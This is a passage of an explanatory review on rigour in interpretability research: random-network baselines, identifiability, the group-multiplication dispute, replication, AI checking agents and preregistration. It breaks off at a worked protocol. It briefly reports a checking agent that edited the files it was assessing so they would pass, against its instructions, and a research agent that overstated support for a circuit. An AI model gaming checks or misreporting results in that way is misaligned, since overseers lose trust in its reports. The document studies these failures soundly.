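The paper cautions against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the input. "The" is always the same part of speech, for example, so a probe that can recognise the word can label it correctly. Random layers scramble the activations but usually leave different words distinguishable, so the probe can still recognise "the" and label it.

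Random guessing is therefore a fair baseline for the claim that a layer contains information. A researcher who claims that the network worked the information out needs to show that the trained network does better than the random one. The place-name experiment sets a particularly demanding standard because it keeps the embeddings learned in training and so tests only what the later layers add.

A failed comparison doesn't rule out that the network uses the information, either. A trained network could pass a word's part of speech along unchanged and use it later. To find out, the researcher would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the output changed.

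### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Probes start with a property the researcher has chosen, whereas sparse autoencoders produce features that somebody has to name. Because there can be tens of thousands of features, researchers often have a language model read texts on which a feature is active and write an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other examples. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's "auto-interpretability" score.

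Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the scores for the trained and random models were similar.

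They also ran a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent identity. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method can detect failure and that the features from random networks captured something real.

Features in the random networks were usually simple and tended to be active on only one token or a few. A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to explain and gets a high score, but a random network can produce it because "Tuesday" always goes in as the same numbers. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues found this difference, which the standard scores had not shown, by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens.

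They claim that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra. Their result doesn't hold everywhere. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, and earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random versions of one-layer language models and chess models.

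Some methods pass this kind of check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in the individual dimensions of a network's activations, without training an autoencoder. When the researchers ran the same search on random versions of three models, they found no coherent features. Of 175 features in each model, none reached the required score in two of the random networks, and 11 did in the third. The researchers attribute the leftover signal to similarities between the input embeddings.

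But they used only one random version of each model. Under the formula above, a single null model can't give a p-value below .5, so their case depends on the size of the gap in average scores, which were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for the random ones.

Another check is to retrain the autoencoder with a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a random version of GPT-2 could also get high auto-interpretability scores but did not recur across seeds. Rerunning the original autoencoder could not have revealed this problem.

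Researchers can also use several measures instead of one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes eight and warns against combining them into a single score. But a method can do well on several measures for the wrong reasons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the researchers fixed the directions that represent the autoencoder's features at random values. In another, they did the same to the weights that determine when each feature is active.

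These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used individual features as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to edit the model's knowledge.

A third version, which matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability, was only partly random. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The main experiment used a model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction is almost perpendicular to any meaningful one. Even from there, a direction could move until its similarity to the meaningful one was about 0.6. A good score for this version may therefore reflect some real learning, so the other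 two versions are stricter tests.

### Does the measure match its name?

Psychologists say that a test has **construct validity** if it measures what it is meant to measure. A timed memory test lacks construct validity if coffee drinkers score higher because they write faster, no matter how often the result replicates.

Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with auto-interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description. Features that track single words can easily score well, so a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has discovered how a network works. The scores may also reflect details of the scoring procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the choice of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of those explanations, and concluded that such choices account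 for most of the variation in scores.

Probes have the same weakness when a researcher trains one to read a concept from a network and then claims that the network computes the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this mismatch between measurement and claim as separate from ordinary statistical error. Testing more sentences would give a more precise estimate of the probe's accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the network computes the concept.

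Vague theories make the mismatch harder to notice. Szollosi and colleagues complained that psychologists often test hypotheses that don't follow from their theories, and the claim that a network "has a model of the world" is open to the same objection. If any ability to predict coordinates from activations counts as support, the claim is hard to refute. The embeddings of place names would meet that standard, perhaps partly because names in the same country often share words or spellings.

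A researcher could make the claim riskier by saying what the network does with the information. She might claim that it uses a stored latitude to decide which of two cities is further north. If she then changes the activations that represent one city's latitude, the network's answer should change in a predictable way. If it doesn't, her claim is wrong, even if her probe is accurate.

Interpretability researchers can check their measures in a way psychologists can't, by building a system whose inner workings they already know. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoders reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of their variation.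 Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction score would have thought the four were equally good, so good reconstruction isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the true features. The experiment can't show what proportion of features autoencoders recover from a real language model, because nobody knows what the true features are, or whether activations are combinations of separate features at all.

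### Two correct circuits for one network

Even a valid measure of a circuit's performance may not single out one circuit. An explanation is **identifiable** if the available evidence supports it and rules out the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how identifiability can fail in a network with only two internal parts.

The input is either 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it always equals the input. A researcher wants to know which parts carry out this behaviour. There are four possible circuits: neither part, A alone, B alone, or both.

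She tests each circuit in the usual way, by ablating the components outside it, which here means setting them to 0. If she keeps only A, then B is 0 and the output equals A, which equals the input, so the circuit works perfectly. By the same reasoning, B alone and both together also work perfectly. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0.

Choosing the smallest circuit that works doesn't decide between A and B, because A alone and B alone are the same size. They also play identical roles, so a general preference for simple or elegant explanations couldn't favour either one. One team could publish A and another B, and each could rerun its own analysis any number of times without finding an error.

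A researcher who ablates one part at a time may make the opposite mistake. If she removes A from the full network, B still produces the right output, and vice versa, so she might conclude that neither part matters. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in GPT-2 small, where backup heads made up for most of the loss of the Name Mover Heads.

To tell the circuits apart, she can set one part to 1 while the input is 0. In the full network, the output becomes 1 whichever part she sets. She then checks what each circuit predicts.

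| Circuit | Matches the network when she ablates the rest? | Output when input is 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when input is 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | No | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | n/a | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with B alone wrongly predicts that setting A has no effect, and the circuit with A alone makes the same mistake about B. Only the circuit with both parts matches the full network every time.

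Researchers can already set A to 1 by patching in its value from an input of 1. Adding tests like this can rule out explanations that had seemed perfect but can't restore ones that have already failed, so dropping a test can only leave the number of seemingly perfect explanations the same or increase it.

In this example, we know which interventions will separate the circuits because we know how the network works. In a large network, a backup part might become active only in certain contexts, and nobody would know in advance where to look. Patching may not be enough either, because one explanation can do well on patching tests without ruling out an incompatible one. Researchers who allow a complicated enough mapping between a network's activations and a proposed algorithm can also get a high score even when the network doesn't implement that algorithm.

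The problem also occurs in networks without two identical parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), in which researchers searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. Many remained after the researchers kept only circuits that were accurate and as small as possible. Chen and colleagues found two accurate but dissimilar circuits in GPT-2, which suggests that larger networks have the same problem.

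Sparse autoencoders raise a similar question. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open concern whether they recover a network's true features, if it has any, or just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers are realists about mechanisms, meaning they think a network implements a particular algorithm and their job is to find it. The two-part network is consistent with this view because it has one definite structure, which we can write down in full. But a realist can't claim to have found the true algorithm while her evidence fits several. She needs to run more tests or report all the explanations that remain. In the example, she could conclude from ablation alone only that either part is sufficient.

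Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict or control a network, a view that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares. On this view, two different explanations can both be good if they serve their purpose. An engineer who only wants to predict the two-part network's output can read A and ignore B, and her predictions will always be right as long as the network runs normally.

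The same explanation wouldn't be enough if she wanted to stop the network from ever producing a 1, because B would still produce it after she disabled A. If the output were a dangerous behaviour in a chatbot, she might test the change on a few prompts where the backup happened to be inactive and wrongly believe that she had removed the behaviour. So a pragmatist doesn't always need a unique explanation, but she does need to rule out the alternatives that would make her intervention fail.

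A feature's usefulness also has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose an engineer uses a feature to detect harmful requests and it catches 90% of them. If a feature from a network with random weights catches 88%, perhaps because harmful requests often contain the same few words, she has a useful detector but almost no evidence about what the trained network has learned.

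## Who checks interpretability findings, and against what standard?

Interpretability researchers check each other's findings when they choose to, and they have no agreed standard for deciding whether an explanation is correct. The field appears to have no project like SCORE, which repeated a sample of published studies, so its replication rate is unknown.

Two papers have published figures that readers might mistake for a replication rate. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored three AI systems on how well they reproduced 16 existing papers, so a low score could mean that the system made a mistake, not that the paper was wrong. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) found at least one reproducibility problem in 93% of 30 projects, but AI agents had produced 20 of those projects, and many of the problems were minor.

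### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers do challenge individual findings. In one well-documented case, two teams studied the same kind of network and described different algorithms.

The network's task is like combining shuffles of five cards. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and call combining two of its members multiplication. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing both. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can test them all. Each neuron in the network's one hidden layer adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't.

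*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians call this way of replacing a group's members with matrices a representation.

Adding hours on a clock is a simpler example. We can represent each hour as a rotation of 30 degrees, so 5 + 9 becomes a rotation of 150 degrees followed by one of 270. The total, 420 degrees, is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To find this answer, a network could undo each candidate's rotation and measure how much rotation is left, using the trace of the resulting matrix (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal). For a rotation by θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero. The right answer, 2 o'clock, leaves no rotation and gives a trace of 2, while 3 o'clock leaves a rotation of 30 degrees and gives a trace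 of 1.73.

For the cards, the proposed algorithm scores each candidate c by

trace of ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹)

where ρ (rho) turns a rearrangement into its matrix and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two sets of these traces accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. They also reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and their products in its neurons. When they removed the parts that the algorithm needs, performance collapsed. Removing the rest did no harm.

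*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated this set-up and reached a different conclusion. It argued that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first card to the fifth position.

In an example adapted from Stander and colleagues, a neuron checks whether doing rearrangement a and then rearrangement b moves the card in position 1 to position 5. Rearrangement a moves this card to some position, and b moves a card from some position to position 5. If those two positions are the same, the answer is yes. The neuron can compare them by adding two numbers.

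| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if a moves the first card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added if b moves the card from here to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when the positions match. The neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons to detect those cases. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing position, it can identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

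Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the five-card task. Removing every neuron that failed to sort rearrangements in this way didn't change accuracy in 126 of them. The researchers found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for a representation that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

The match between traces and output scores couldn't establish that the network used the matrix algorithm. In the main representation for five cards, a rearrangement's trace is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus 1. The matrix algorithm's score for c is therefore the number of cards that ab and c send to the same position, minus 1. A network that simply counted those cards would rank the candidates identically. Stander and colleagues made a more general version of this argument, and said that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation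 too.

### How a third team reconciled them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on the five-card task. Every network they examined had the main properties that the earlier teams had separately noticed. Each neuron used only one representation and sorted rearrangements into cosets.

Both earlier teams missed the connection between these properties. The main representation acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card, and its matrices shuffle those vectors. Each neuron corresponds to one of the 25 pairs of these vectors. The neuron's numbers therefore come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues thought, but they change only when a particular card's position changes, as Stander and colleagues thought.

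This also explained why networks learn the main representation much more often than another one of the same size. The other representation shuffles at least ten vectors, so the network would need 100 neurons for it instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate each network was. They built an idealised network that followed an explanation exactly and calculated how far its score for the right answer led the next best score. They also calculated the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is bigger than this difference, the real network must give the right answer. A vague explanation allows a larger difference, so the accuracy they can prove from it is lower.

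The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. Chughtai and colleagues' account didn't give a useful guarantee either, because they hadn't explained how the neurons multiply matrices.

The new explanation also yielded no guarantee for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks departed from it in specific ways, and they claim to understand only about half of all the networks. They also warn that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone may have translated a good explanation into a poor proof.

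Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation by altering the network and confirming that its accuracy changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that the explanation couldn't fit, and the results went in the same direction. The original experiments could have refuted the explanation, but passing them only weakly supported it. Other interpretability findings that rely on similar tests may have the same weakness.

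*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites this dispute as a case where inconsistent methods made two papers "incomparable". That seems wrong, because Stander and colleagues copied the original set-up, and Wu and colleagues describe their task and architecture as identical to those of both earlier papers. The teams disagreed about how to interpret the same kind of network.

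Psychologists could not settle the argument over the 2015 replications this way, because nobody could recreate the original participants and conditions. In this case, anyone could train a hundred new networks and read every weight. That access wasn't enough to settle the dispute, since the first two teams both had it. The dispute moved forward when somebody found the missing structure and a way to score the explanations.

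This took about 20 months, even though the network had only one hidden layer, mathematicians understand the task completely, and researchers could list every possible input. Researchers who study language models have none of these advantages.

Theorists have since confirmed part of what the teams agreed on. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron in a simplified network trained on every input settles on a single representation (or a closely related pair). *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists variation in the choice of representations across random seeds as an open problem.

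### Who repeats the work?

Organised checking of interpretability findings is new and small-scale. Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety studies, ran a fellowship for this work in summer 2026. Its fellows found that some authors had never released their code, and that some of the published code was incomplete or used different settings from the paper.

Some of the fellowship's results came from repeating old experiments on newer models. For example, Google's experiments on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning gave similar results for GPT-5.5. This is useful, but it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its internal mechanisms. Second Look Research concentrates on influential papers, so even a full list of its successes and failures would not give a replication rate for the field.

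Safety researchers have complained in online forums that well-regarded papers often fail to replicate and that hardly anyone funds the work of checking them. One critic estimated that a junior researcher could judge a paper's reliability in 10 to 25 hours, though a team that tried this with another paper needed far longer. The critic didn't name the papers that had failed to replicate, so readers couldn't tell how serious the failures were.

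Another researcher in that debate worried that replicators would confuse poorly documented results with false ones. Suppose a circuit appears only when a researcher takes her replacement activations from one set of sentences, and her paper doesn't say which set. A colleague who uses other sentences won't find the circuit. Her result is still right, though badly documented, if she claimed only that her procedure produces the circuit, but the failure is evidence against a claim that the network generally works this way. The colleague should therefore ask her for the missing details, then compare the conditions under which the result appears with those her claim covers.

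Someone checking a finding has to decide whether to run the original researcher's code or write their own. Running the original code is quicker, but it will repeat any bug. Miller and colleagues reimplemented earlier methods when they examined the Mary and John circuit. Reimplementing takes much longer, but it makes mistakes and poor design choices easier to notice.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

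Bai and colleagues built a set of AI agents to help check interpretability findings. Reviewers usually read only the paper, but these agents also read the code and data, rerun the experiments, and test the findings on a new model or new inputs. They answer a checklist of 23 yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, the results can be reproduced, and the findings generalise.

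The team tested the agents on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published finding. In another ten, an AI agent had investigated an open question, such as which circuit detects sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten. Three of the paper's authors also judged the projects, with one author per project.

The agents agreed with the human judges on 81% to 89% of checks, depending on the category. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agents from running the code, or let them read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

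The human judges found 87 failures, and the agents caught 67 of them. The agents also reported 51 failures that the humans had not. Bai and colleagues count these as problems that the humans overlooked, and some clearly were. For example, one research agent had calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, while the full dataset gave 0.72. Other disagreements were about how to read the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as a fault. If the human judgments were all correct, 43% of the failures the agents reported would be false alarms. The true figure is probably lower, but nobody outside the team has checked.

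The 93% figure for reproducibility problems sounds worse than it is. A project had to pass each of 11 reproducibility checks in three separate runs. If each check failed independently 20% of the time, 91% of projects would fail at least one. Most failures involved running the code, often because of missing packages or mismatched data sizes, and the research agents often fixed these errors a few steps later. Checks on the replication itself, such as whether its results matched the original, failed 13% of the time.

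Some failures were more serious. A research agent studying the Mary and John task wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, but that circuit preserved −4.2% of the network's performance, meaning the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. One of the human-written projects was missing the code for two analyses reported in its paper.

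The checking agents also need supervision. In early runs, one agent sometimes edited the files it was meant to assess so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files.

### The case for benchmarks

A checker can confirm that the code runs and the numbers match, but still needs a standard for deciding whether an explanation is right. In much of machine learning, researchers use benchmarks, public tests that give every system a comparable score.

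Some researchers argue that benchmarks have protected the rest of machine learning from weak statistics. Suppose an engineer tries 50 changes to an image classifier and reports the best one without correcting for the other 49. If the improvement was luck, it will probably disappear when other people use the change on new images. Bad ideas are therefore dropped fairly quickly, even if engineers rarely calculate a p-value. On this argument, interpretability researchers have copied the engineers' fast, informal habits but have no score that would expose their mistakes.

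The argument explains why a field can make progress despite careless statistics, but it has limits. Engineers can tune their systems to a benchmark that everyone has used for years, so a high score may not carry over to new data. A high score also doesn't show how a system works. The group-multiplication networks were almost perfectly accurate, but their accuracy didn't show which algorithm they used. An engineer who raised a classifier's score could be just as wrong about why her change worked.

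Interpretability researchers have started to build benchmarks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits and for locating particular variables in a network's activations. Shared tasks and scores make new methods easier to compare. But the benchmark ranks methods, and a good method can still give a wrong answer about a particular network. It also standardizes choices such as the ablation method without showing that they are the right ones.

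### Networks with known mechanisms

A researcher can test a method more directly on a system whose workings she already knows. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods this way on a simple microprocessor. For example, they disabled parts of it to see what stopped working. The results looked plausible but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. A scientist who didn't have the chip's design to compare them with might have believed them.

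Interpretability researchers can build a network around a known program, as Miller and colleagues did, or train one to follow a chosen algorithm. They can then check whether an interpretability method recovers that algorithm. A method that fails on such a network shouldn't be trusted on harder ones without a good reason.

A method's success is harder to interpret. If the researcher forces the network to use her algorithm, the network may be unusually tidy, and a method that works on it could fail on an ordinary one. If she trains the network normally, it may learn a different algorithm from the one she expects. The group-multiplication networks were trained normally, so although the correct outputs were known, three teams still needed to work out how the networks computed them.

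Proofs like those of Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because they test an explanation of a normally trained network. Unlike ablation, they also penalise vague explanations. So far, though, this evidence comes from networks small enough for a computer to try every input in a few seconds.

### Is the explanation useful?

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps with a practical task more than a simpler method would. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders this way by trying to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training examples. Ordinary probes trained directly on the network's activations did better than probes that used the autoencoders' features. The team published these disappointing results and decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

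The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, so it had the same reasons to leave a negative result unpublished as the psychology researchers who abandoned null results. It published the result anyway. This public correction was valuable because other teams could reconsider their own plans without repeating the work.

Later evidence has been mixed. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored highly, which supports the sceptics. But the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues identified were important, which suggests that autoencoders do find something real.

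The practical test also tends to use tasks on which the simpler method is strong. To train an ordinary probe, a researcher needs labelled examples of the concept. Harmful requests are easy to find, but nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. A sparse autoencoder might still suggest such a concept, and a comparison on harmful requests wouldn't measure that ability.

And as the comparisons with random networks showed, a useful detector may reveal little about what a network has learned.

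### Reviewing findings after publication

Lan and colleagues think the field should develop its standards gradually, through "continuous reviewing". They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and small follow-up results at any time. Much of this is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Experts would write guidelines based on the practices that proved useful, such as running a method on a random network or reporting the cases where it failed.

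They also want a system that records which claims depend on which evidence. For example, *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account from *A Toy Model of Universality* to a new kind of arithmetic. With such a system, readers of either paper could see that other teams had disputed part of that account and what those teams had found.

Lan and colleagues think it is good for a new field to begin "free-form and flexible", as interpretability did, because researchers can't write sensible rules before they know which methods work. In their view, the field now has enough experience to start writing standards. They want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements and to stay open to revision, which should reduce the risk of locking in a bad practice.

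The proposal depends on people contributing, but researchers get little credit for checking someone else's work. A replication may take weeks and is hard to publish, especially if it succeeds. The platform would give researchers somewhere to post the results, but it wouldn't pay for their time or help them get a job.

Guidelines would not have resolved the group-multiplication dispute either. Lan and colleagues recommend supporting explanations with interventions such as ablation, which both original teams had done. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want the guidelines to be only one part of judging a study.

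## Which of psychology's reforms should interpretability adopt?

Interpretability researchers can adopt open code and multiverse analysis almost unchanged. Larger samples help them less, unless the extra data come from new templates or new networks. Preregistration and registered reports need the most adapting, because both work best when data take weeks to collect, and interpretability researchers can often collect theirs in minutes.

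| Reform | Fault it targets | Form in psychology | Form for networks | Main weakness for networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data and code | Mistakes that nobody can find | Share the data and the analysis code | Share code, prompts, exact model versions and a log of every run | Researchers can leave runs out of the log |
| Multiverse analysis | Results that depend on one arbitrary choice | Run all defensible analyses of a dataset | Vary the metric, ablation method, prompts and tool seed | Researchers decide which options are defensible |
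| Larger samples | Low power and exaggerated effects | Test more people | Test more templates, sources, seeds and networks | Extra prompts are cheap but may add little information |
| Organised replication | Unreliable findings that go unnoticed | Several laboratories repeat a study | Other groups run a fixed test on new inputs and networks | Replicators get little credit and may reuse faulty code |
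| Preregistration | Analyses chosen after seeing the results | Register a plan before collecting data | Register a plan, then test it on something the author hasn't seen | The author may have run the test already |
| Registered reports | Null results that nobody publishes | Reviewers accept the plan before the data exist | Reviewers accept the plan for an expensive or one-off experiment | Review takes longer than most experiments |

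### Open code, multiverse analysis and samples

Interpretability researchers can usually share their work more easily than psychologists can. They rarely have to protect participants' privacy, and if the network is public, a colleague can download an identical copy.

A paper's code usually contains only the final analysis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that open code is not enough even when anyone can cheaply rerun an experiment, because the code lets others repeat one analysis without showing which prompts and settings the researcher tried first, and busy reviewers are unlikely to test the alternatives themselves. A log of every run would fill part of this gap. If the model belongs to a company, researchers should also save its inputs and outputs, because the company may change the model without changing its name.

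Multiverse analysis suits networks well because a researcher can vary the experiment itself as well as the analysis. Mahale also proposes that an analyst find the proportion of specifications that support the most common claim, and that a regulator accept the claim only if that proportion is high enough, for example 80%. The regulator then doesn't have to decide which specification is best.

For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, only 41% of specifications supported the most common claim. When Mahale allowed only two possible claims, both vaguer, 73% of specifications agreed on one of them, which is still below 80%. An analyst could pass a rule requiring 80% support by making her claim vague enough, so a regulator would also need to check that the claim is specific enough to be useful.

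To get a larger sample of networks, researchers can borrow the design of *Many Labs 2* by having several groups run the same test, each on a different network.

### Preregistration when data are nearly free

Suppose the coffee psychologist registers her plan on 1 March and then spends six weeks testing 128 people. She can't have written the plan to fit the results, because she didn't have them yet. An interpretability researcher could test a circuit with several ablation methods in the morning, register the one that scored best at noon and run the test again in the afternoon. Her timestamp would be genuine, but readers couldn't tell from it that she had already seen results when she registered.

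The gap between plan and paper can be short. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026, ran thousands of specifications and dated the paper 12 August. Mahale took unusually thorough precautions, drafting two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and keeping a file of deviations that recorded whether each decision came before or after the relevant result. Before locking the plan, Mahale also disclosed a trial run on six of the study's cells (combinations of search settings), which had already shown how unevenly the threshold would reject circuits.

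The plan also made it harder to hide a wrong prediction. Mahale had predicted that claims from discovered circuits would be about as stable as claims from random circuits, and reported that the prediction was wrong.

There is no sign that Mahale looked at more than the trial run. But a less scrupulous researcher could have run the whole study first and left the same public record. Mahale's timestamp comes from a code repository entry, which is normally dated by the author's own computer. A deposit with an independent registry would be stronger evidence of when the plan existed, though not of what its author already knew.

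*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search through so many of them. The paper is responding to economists who doubt the benefit of preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". It also points out that people who write meta-analyses now routinely register their plans, although the studies they analyse are already available.

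The reply establishes that researchers need protection, but a timestamp protects only against searching done after registration. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* therefore requires researchers to disclose their earlier tests, including how many prompts and models they tried, and to confirm that they haven't started collecting the final data. If a researcher discloses that she tried 15 prompts, readers can be more cautious about her result, though a dishonest researcher could lie.

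PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews research plans before the results exist, grades studies by how well they rule out this problem. At Level 6, none of the data exist until the reviewers have accepted the plan. At Level 4, some of the data already exist and the authors could look at them, but they certify that they haven't. A study of a public network is usually closer to Level 4. To get closer to Level 6, researchers have to test their claims on something they couldn't have seen.

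### Testing on something new

One option is to choose the test inputs at random after registration. The researcher registers her analysis and the program that generates her test sentences. She also names a future public random number, such as the result of a lottery draw on a certain date, to seed the program. Nobody knows in advance which sentences the program will generate, so she can't pick her method because it happens to suit them.

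A new random seed gives little protection if the program always uses the same ten templates. The researcher could already have tested thousands of similar sentences and know almost exactly what score to expect. In Mahale's data, the seed hardly affected the claims, while the metric affected them more than any other choice. A researcher who had already found the metric that favoured her claim would risk very little by accepting a new seed. The random number should therefore also determine which templates or sources the program uses, preferably from a large collection that somebody else prepared.

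Researchers can also register a prediction about a model or checkpoint that nobody has released yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* takes its title from this idea. The plan has to explain how to find the mechanism in the new model, because a head's index in the old model doesn't identify the corresponding head in the new one. Even if the prediction fails, the claim might still be true of the old model. If the model is small, researchers can train a new one themselves, using a public random number to set its starting weights.

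Mahale has registered criteria for failure for a planned replication on Pythia-160m. But that model has been public for years, so readers must still trust that Mahale hadn't run the test before registering them.

The strongest safeguard is for another group to choose the inputs and run the test. The original researcher then can't adjust her method after seeing the results, and the second group has less reason to want a positive result. Finding a group willing to do this is hard, but researchers now have a prominent place to publish such work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026, according to its *MLRC 2026*.

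### What machine-learning researchers have tried

Machine-learning researchers have experimented with these ideas for several years, though mostly outside interpretability. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found that preregistration was rare in natural language processing and urged researchers in the field to adopt it.

The largest trials of pre-registration in machine learning were workshops at NeurIPS. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that reviewers cared too much about whether a system beat earlier scores, so researchers left out negative results and other groups wasted time repeating the same experiments. At their workshop, reviewers judged papers that had no results yet. As *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out, most other fields would call these registered reports.

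Researchers completed many of the 2020 studies. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers with results. The 2021 workshop's organisers called the 2020 workshop a success and said several people had asked them to repeat it.

The 2021 workshop produced less. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, but the proceedings contain only three finished papers, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). Some of the other teams may have published elsewhere. One accepted proposal close to interpretability, on methods for measuring which parts of an input matter to a network, isn't among the three.

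The format might not suit quick experiments because researchers have to wait for a decision on their proposals before they start. They had to submit proposals by 19 September 2021, waited until 22 October for a decision, and had until 7 May 2022 to submit results. A month's wait is reasonable for a study that takes half a year, but few people would accept it for a ten-minute test.

No major machine-learning conference appears to offer a registered-report track now. ICSME's *Call for Registrations* invited registered reports for a software-engineering conference held in September 2026, although the organisers were still finalising their agreement with the journal that would publish the results. *Nature* reportedly opened its registered reports to all disciplines in 2026, but few interpretability studies would meet its standards for importance. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning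 Research* is a partial alternative. It says it puts technical correctness above "subjective significance", which should make null results easier to publish, but this policy gives researchers no guarantee of publication before they have results.

Registered reports would be most useful for interpretability experiments that researchers can't easily repeat, such as training many large networks, paying people to rate thousands of replies, or using a company's unreleased model for a week. Reviewers' advice could prevent a mistake that would be hard to correct, and the researcher couldn't secretly run the experiment before submitting the plan.

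### A worked protocol for a flattery feature

Suppose a researcher has trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a chatbot's activations. She thinks one feature represents flattery because it is active on texts such as "What a brilliant essay!" She could test her claim as follows.

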